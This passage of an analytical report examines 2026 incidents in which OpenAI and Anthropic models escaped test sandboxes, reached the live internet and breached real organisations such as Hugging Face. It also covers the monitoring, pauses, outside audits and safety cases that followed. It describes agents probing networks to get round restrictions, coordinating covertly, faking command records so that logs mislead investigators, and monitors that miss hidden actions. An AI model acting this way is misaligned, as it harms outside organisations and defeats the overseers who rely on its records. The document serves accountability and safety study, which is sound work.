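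This was a stronger response than Tesla's recall or OpenAI's own promises after the flattering update, because OpenAI changed the system first and relied on people's vigilance last. The tests had continued in June because nobody with both the information and the authority decided to stop them. The remedy for that, in the final row, was the least finished part of the plan. This is a weakness because technical barriers can't make up for poor decisions once agents get through them.

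The new monitoring covers a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described classifiers that inspect this activity at every token, or fragment of text, the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine it. This could help if a model's written reasoning leaves out what it is doing. The agents in July were unusually easy to read because they were explicit even about their attempts to deceive the test's grader.

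### Would the new monitoring have caught the agents?

OpenAI ran its current monitors over the records of the July incident and claimed that, if they had been running then, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

But OpenAI had already used what it learned from investigating the same incident to improve the monitors' ability to detect this type of behaviour, so catching these agents is weak evidence of how well the monitors would handle new cases. OpenAI also gave no false alarm rate with the claim, which matters because a monitor that paged someone about every agent would have caught these agents too.

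False alarms matter because staff have to answer them. If OpenAI ran a million agent sessions a week and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 (both figures are invented), staff would get 100 false alarms a week, or about one every 100 minutes, day and night. If one real escape a week also set off an alarm, anyone who assumed that every alarm was false would be right about 99% of the time.

Even if the claim is true, the warning might have come after the escape. Agents got back onto the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server, so a page sent "more than a day" before the breach could have arrived two days after they got out. There would still have been time to protect Hugging Face by stopping the test.

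But OpenAI's staff had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and did not stop the test. Another alert in July would have helped only if the people who received it had chosen to stop the test. OpenAI's claim therefore depends less on the monitor than on the new rule that staff must pause a run when they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. An escape in September tested both the monitor and the rule.

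### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and intended it to have no access to the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's incident report, the agent responded to failed searches by guessing that the question came from a well-known benchmark and looking for the answer in a stored copy of that benchmark. The answer wasn't there either, so the agent began testing the network. It found a gap in the filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot.

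The agent asked about France to check that the connection worked, and received the reply "The capital of France is Paris". It then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen included clues from the task, and in four the agent asked for ways to get fuller web access.

(One wire report, carried in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, dates the escape to 2 September. That is almost certainly a mistake. OpenAI's incident report gives 20 September, and the company later said that it resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" later, which leads back to the same date.)

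The hazard behind the July breach recurred in September. A persistent model with a task it couldn't solve again got around its network restrictions to look for an answer. This happened 62 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and 25 days after it published its plan. The harm was far smaller because the agent didn't break into anything and only sent questions to a public chatbot.

The monitoring worked in September. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In July, eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them. The September escape is also much better evidence that the monitors work than OpenAI's replay of the July incident, because the agent used a route that the monitors'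 designers had presumably not seen.

The automatic shutdown failed and the run continued. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert was acknowledged.

That was five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed, if the rule applied to this alert. In July the same step had taken five and a half hours. OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice an escape from days to minutes, but had only about halved the time it took to act on an alert.

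The containment measures fell short too. In its August plan, OpenAI had described two separate network barriers for high-risk code and said there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward". Either this training run fell outside the high-risk category or the barriers had a gap. The hospital ranking does not account for actions that are strong in design but fail because someone has configured them wrongly. Training the model to behave had not been enough either, since by OpenAI's account the reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly.

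OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tried harder to break its own defences.

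This decision is good evidence that OpenAI's practice had changed. In June its staff had let a test continue after agents used an internal server to get into the network, whereas in September the company halted its most important work after an agent asked a chatbot trivia questions. It is unclear how long the full pause lasted. OpenAI counts 11 days from 20 September, but at first it stopped only the affected run. It decided on the wider pause later and announced it by 25 September.

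### Training without the internet

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access and practise browsing on stored web pages instead. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quoted the company as calling this "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

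Taking all such training offline is a strong action, because a model cannot misuse a connection that does not exist. It also makes the training environment worse, since a stored copy of the web is less useful for learning than the live web. But the agent that escaped in September was already supposed to be working offline. The new policy extends that condition to the rest of OpenAI's frontier training, and its effectiveness depends on the barriers that enforce it.

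OpenAI red-teamed those barriers, attacking them itself to find their weaknesses. It told teams of agents to escape from their sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were not supposed to contact. They did all three. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. In one experiment, agents passed information between isolated environments without a network connection or any shared files.

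One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites' software relies on. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's discovery led them to release one.

OpenAI said that it had repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before training resumed. According to The Tribune, it also said that none of the routes its agents had found to the internet was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. Easy routes that the monitors notice are tolerable only if someone stops the agent promptly, which had not happened in September. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported in October that an earlier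 review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

The red-teaming is nevertheless the closest thing to a proper hazard assessment in this case. OpenAI searched for ways its system could fail, fixed what it found and only then resumed work. The same search in June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI says it had also tested and validated the July sandbox, so it had not skipped assessment altogether, but its earlier tests evidently did not match the abilities of the models inside. By late June it had seen those models get out, so a search of this kind was an obvious next step, even if it wasn't yet standard in the industry.

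### Telling the organisations affected

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past actions. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

If agents went beyond their limits in ways that affected more than 100 organisations, such behaviour was not rare, which casts doubt on OpenAI's explanation of the breach. In August the company described it as an "outlier scenario" that had needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The breach at Hugging Face may still have been exceptionally severe. Many of the other cases may be trivial, and one agent could have affected several organisations.

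Some of the cases involved governments. In June an agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September. It said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. OpenAI also confirmed that agents had used keys they found online to access data from the US Census Bureau. Transluce, a research group, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a website of the US Department of Education. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that the attempts had succeeded.

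OpenAI gave notice of the Medicare case after a delay of two to four months, whereas it notified Hugging Face within a few hours of making the connection. How bad the delay looks depends on when OpenAI found out. If its review turned up the case only in September, OpenAI was slow to detect it but may have given notice promptly. If staff knew in June or July, they left a government unaware of a weakness in its system.

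Another case suggests that OpenAI sometimes kept quiet about what it knew. Agents had posted thousands of messages on a German wiki, using it as a message board much as others had used the package server. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that the company did not disclose this while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The outlet's word "hid" implies intent, which the delay alone doesn't prove. OpenAI later said it was developing a framework for deciding what to disclose, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

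Sam Altman defended the pace of disclosure in a September statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. He said that OpenAI was ranking cases by severity and adding staff and other resources. He also said it would be as transparent as it could, but that other companies should decide whether to make public the vulnerabilities its agents had found in their systems. That last point is a sound reason not to publish a flaw before its owner has fixed it, but it does not justify a delay in telling the owner, who cannot fix a flaw without knowing about it.

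## Anthropic, Meta and Google: breaches found after OpenAI's disclosure

After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026, every other developer knew that a model taking a hacking test could end up attacking a real company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own tests two days later. Within a day it had found three breaches of real organisations, the earliest from April.

### Three months unnoticed, one day to find

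Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day. They identified the three breaches on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

In each case Claude was looking for a hidden flag in a test environment built by Irregular, an outside security firm. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Claude then broke into real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was still trying to reach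 the third.

Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection, so whether the breach was foreseeable depends on whether a standard check would have found it. The tests were safe only if they were isolated, because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that ship with its products. One of the most basic security checks, trying to reach a website from inside the test environment before starting the test, would have exposed the fault.

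### The security drive that overlooked testing

Anthropic had made security a priority before anyone found the breaches. In early April it put a company-wide effort to harden its defences ahead of other work, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates these moves to April, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* can be read as placing them after the incidents. By early summer, still before the breaches were found, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

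The April effort was therefore closer to a hazard assessment than to a post-incident response, and it overlooked the hazard that mattered here. Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. The oversight is understandable, because the tests ran on separate machines with no route to Anthropic's customer data or sensitive systems. They looked harmless to anyone worried about what an intruder might steal from Anthropic, but they endangered people outside the company.

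### From a faulty test to a faulty model

In its first diagnosis, on 30 July, Anthropic largely blamed the set-up and considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Given its prompt, Claude had arguably been reasonable to treat real companies as part of an exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped once it identified its target as real.

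Five days later, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. Mythos 5 had also carried out one of the three breaches Anthropic had found. A connection left open by mistake could not explain the new case, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

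By 31 August Anthropic was blaming the models too. It named two faults: motivated reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue) and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. It still thought the misleading prompt had contributed.

The fullest analysis is Anthropic's alignment assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. It focuses on Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly identified about 1% as real during the incident.

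To test whether the model attacked because it wrongly believed the systems weren't real, the researchers replayed the incident from just before it committed to its plan and inserted signs that they were. The model acknowledged that the systems might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11% without the signs, but the share in which it went ahead with the attack stayed at about 45%.

Another replay points the other way. When a line of output stated outright that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief did matter, then, but only once the evidence left no room for doubt. Mythos 5 seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission. (Replays start from a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, which may make it look more persistent than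 it would be from a fresh start.)

The fact that the research model stopped was also less reassuring than it first seemed, because when the researchers replayed its transcript from that point, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic now says it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It says it made this mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure was right because the affected organisations needed to know, but Anthropic could have published the facts in July without committing to an explanation.

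### Pauses and rules for outside testers

Anthropic later restarted its own hacking tests and those run by outside firms, under new conditions. It also spent several weeks with the riskier training environments for unreleased models paused. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic chose these pauses under a policy it had recently loosened. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the rewrite dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Axios adds that Anthropic had argued there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. The summer's pauses show that Anthropic can still stop without the pledge, and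 that the decision now depends more on its leaders' judgment at the time.

The main technical change was a classifier that checks whether a model is probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a strong measure if it works, but the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September is a reason to test it thoroughly.

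Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, most of which address a particular failure.

| What had gone wrong | What testers should now do |
|---|---|
| The internet was open without anyone realising | Allow no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation |
| The prompt claimed that there was no internet access | Give an instruction not to use the internet, instead of a claim about it |
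| No prompt listed the permitted targets | State the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt |
| Some models could not reach their intended target | Confirm beforehand that the task is solvable |
| Nobody stopped the runs while they were happening | Monitor continuously, and end any run that goes out of bounds |
| OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed sandbox | Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access |

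The first practice would have prevented all the breaches in Irregular's tests. It would also help inside Anthropic, which reviewed its own recent tests and found that models had used sandbox misconfigurations, though none of these had led to a breach outside the company.

Written boundaries are much weaker. When the researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed the reminder. The runs behind the breaches each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A boundary stated at the outset might work better than a reminder given to a model already off course, but it would be unwise to count on that.

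Checking beforehand that a task was solvable would also have missed the cause of a fourth breach, which Anthropic found later. The model made the task impossible by giving its target a network address that clashed with another machine's. It then tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. A working way to quit might have prevented the breach.

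### The same supplier at Meta and Google

Meta and Google have reportedly disclosed breaches by their own models during tests by Irregular. This comparison does not establish how those breaches were found or what each company changed, so here they suggest only that one supplier's tests can expose several developers to the same hazard.

A shared supplier can protect all its customers by repairing every test environment, whereas a repair at one developer leaves the others exposed. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good attitude for a customer, but Irregular, as the supplier, is better placed to find every test with the same fault. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and Chan quoted its call for closer cooperation across the industry.

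### What the audits before release had missed

Anthropic audits each model's behaviour before release. These audits had found milder forms of misalignment but gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had described reckless behaviour in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

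A training decision may have mattered as much as the missing test. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach a model its limits and one without. An example is an impossible task that rewards the model for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks had slightly worse alignment scores, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

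Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The case resembles OpenAI's flattering update, which also went ahead because people liked using it. But Anthropic had only a faint warning, because the drop in alignment scores was within the normal variation between training runs. It also had some weak evidence that the omitted tasks made models lazy.

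Anthropic has since added three scenarios to its standard pre-release testing. One is a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going out of bounds. Another gives models tasks they cannot complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. The third imitates parts of the attack on Hugging Face. No production model attacked the imitation Hugging Face in Anthropic's tests, but a model that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The other two scenarios produced more varied results.

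| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the hacking exercise both did worse than Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a real company in April's tests or soon after. The figures show recovery from one unusually bad model more clearly than steady progress. Attempts to escape a sandbox have fallen more consistently.

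These rates come from simulations in which an automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of what those models would do if they knew that the target was real.

### The breach that the first search missed

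The fourth breach, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened first, in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company's July search had covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had access. Staff found these transcripts while assembling records for METR, which Anthropic had engaged to investigate independently.

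The failure was in choosing what to search, so examining the same 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped. In January, the early Opus 4.6 got out by the same route that the internal research model used months later. If anyone had noticed that first breach at the time, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the route, and a check of Irregular's other tests might have prevented the remaining breaches too.

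Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

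The wider search provides much better evidence than the July search, but it depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, also built on Claude, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 breach because it treated the model's references to a simulation as evidence that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when researchers left only the actions and their results. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 breach again, so its reviewer did not make the same mistake in that case.

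### Casar's objection

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic questions on 10 August and considered its reply of 24 August insufficient. In a second letter, on 2 September, he objected that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had started its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raised the same objection to the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. (He describes all 141,006 runs as having open internet access, but the figure counts runs in which Claude could have obtained it.)

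The objection is sound for the systems Anthropic had at the time. Its sampling had missed the January breach for about seven months. Anthropic replied in general terms that the safeguards on its released products would have blocked the behaviour. When it later tested this claim, it found that the hacking filters on one of those products would have stopped the three breaches found in July. But the filters reacted to the instructions for the exercise, within the first few thousand words, so they would also have stopped legitimate hacking tests, which is why Anthropic does not use them in such tests. Its new blocking monitors are a better answer, and they reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's own tests.

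Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were only three incidents. A week after his second letter, the company disclosed a fourth. The September assessment met some of his other demands by giving the results of the replay experiments and releasing the Mythos 5 transcript. He had also asked how often Anthropic's internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. A finding of no other cases "of similar or worse severity" does not answer that question, because it leaves out less severe cases.

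### A risk rating corrected six months later

Anthropic has also had to correct one of its published hazard assessments. Its policy requires periodic reports on the risks of its models. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of the company's models helping someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as very low. In August, the second report changed the February rating to low.

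The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and chat with Claude. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so there is no record of what the filters would have caught.

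The February report did not address these platforms as a source of risk. A list of everyone who could converse with the models, and of the filters that applied to each group, would have revealed the gap without anyone having to predict an unusual attack. METR's (2026) outside review covered the report's section on automated AI research, so it would not have brought up contractors' access to biological information.

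As far as Anthropic can tell, this was a near miss. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate tests of a model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate case on the same platforms, however, a few contractors did exploit a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

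Anthropic published details of the correction that few outsiders could have discovered, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, an independent commentary, calls the correction "quiet". The company also sensibly inferred from its mistake that similar gaps were more likely to exist. It raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less sure of them.

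## Outside audits and shared standards adopted after the 2026 incidents

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins comes from the companies whose models carried them out. Outsiders have since examined parts of the record at OpenAI, which has agreed to give more outsiders access. OpenAI has also published guidelines for approving training runs and signed an accord at the White House.

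Some outside assessment came before the incidents. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Before the assessment window closed in mid-March, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation without anyone at Anthropic noticing. The pilot covered agents the companies used internally, so a hacking test built by an outside firm may have been beyond its scope.

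### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of its agents' behaviour, eight days after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and the terms they worked under.

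About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a kind of manager and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers.

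Agents also learned to falsify their records by running one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes investigators found were small trials, but the technique is worrying because investigators depend on these records.

The investigators did not have time to read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 400 tokens a minute needs about 42 hours to read one million. Three people working ten-hour days for six days could have read about four transcripts of that length, and there were roughly 1,300, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR warned that the agents' biases had probably influenced its impressions.

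OpenAI gave the investigators better evidence when they asked for it. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. The investigators then traced 100 random messages back to their authors and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

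The investigation's scope was much narrower than the access investigators had. According to The Decoder, METR had recently said that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should include examining whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. The seven questions that OpenAI and METR agreed on left out both matters, as well as how effective OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were. The outside evidence therefore gives a good account of what the agents did in July, but it provides almost no information about why staff let the test continue in June and none for judging the repairs.

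OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis.

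METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It acknowledged that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also reviewed the system that monitors the agents OpenAI uses internally. One researcher from each worked at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Their review was closer to a hazard assessment because they looked for ways an agent could evade monitoring, whether or not one had done so.

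According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR found an exploit that could hide hundreds of an agent's actions and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI's Codex coding agents could also, in principle, get around their restrictions and do anything the person running them had permission to do.

The researchers estimated that the monitoring system could cover only 75% to 94% of traffic for internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. The estimate describes the system on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI claimed to monitor all internal deployments that use tools.

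The findings became public on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the review ended and three weeks after OpenAI resumed frontier training. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

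### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' announcements describe their tasks.

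| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developers' control, during training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
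| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Outside evaluators get different amounts of time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027.

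Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most explicit about terms. The staff who take part need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment and controls its own report, although OpenAI can request redactions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

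The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because the main attacker at Hugging Face was an internal model, as was the one that escaped in September. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, it could tell the board committee but not the public or a company the model might attack next.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. He hopes they are a step toward meeting it.

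### For and against voluntary audits

The voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach was fast. The researchers reached an agreement, arrived that evening, and published four weeks later, whereas the NTSB expected its investigation of Waymo and the school buses to take at least a year. The researchers also saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show to outsiders, and they already knew how to test such models. A government body without that experience would have struggled to learn how in August.

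Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the November agreements because OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff, can choose which of its own employees some assessors interview, and gives each organisation different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The criticism is largely right about independence, but the assessors' findings can still be useful. OpenAI also helped set the terms of the monitoring review, and that review still found flaws that OpenAI needed to fix.

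Auditors may not need the power to stop a training run. None of these assessors has it, and after a bad finding the decision stays with OpenAI. The NTSB cannot stop anyone from driving either, but it can demand a company's records, and a company that dislikes its last report cannot keep it from investigating the next crash. Giving AI auditors the same powers would remove the pressure METR admitted to, even if the power to halt work stayed with a regulator.

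California may obtain some records through a lawsuit. It sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over documents, though usually long after the incident.

### A safety case before each training run

Developers write safety cases before starting a system, while audits can find weaknesses in one that is already running. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan were rethinking the idea's foundations in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* in March 2026, before the incidents became known. OpenAI publicly took up the idea on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing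 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should repair faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and have models attack the sandbox and every service within reach to find gaps. They should also store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, which would help prevent the kind of tampering METR found. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. If a grader penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Monitors that read its reasoning would then miss the plan.

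The organisational rules in OpenAI's guidelines are more unusual. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, judges the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the training run. If staff later discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

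The September escape shows why the dissenting report could be valuable. OpenAI had written a safety case for that run, but nobody had tested its assumption about internet access hard enough. A colleague assigned to attack the safety case might have started with that assumption. But a dissenter who shares an employer and a deadline with the training team could also learn to raise only minor points. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to verify safety cases, and Transluce's agreement includes the documentation, so outsiders may soon be able to tell whether dissenters are challenging important assumptions or only minor ones.

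OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be a huge improvement.

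Disclosure is a weaker part of the September guidelines, under which developers should inform affected third parties as soon as possible and publish their conclusions and improvements when the investigation ends. As 卜 reports them, neither step has a deadline in days. A company can postpone publication by keeping its investigation open, and "as soon as possible" might still have allowed the months that passed before Australia heard about the Medicare portal.

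Outside testers also have to pass on warnings. The UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had acted outside the permitted limits of a test that began on 25 July. In response, OpenAI planned clearer rules for how developers and the organisations that test their models notify each other.

### The White House accord and a common standard

A developer that sets strict rules for itself may fall behind competitors that do not. OpenAI made this argument after its autumn pause, saying that the pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had no assurance other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

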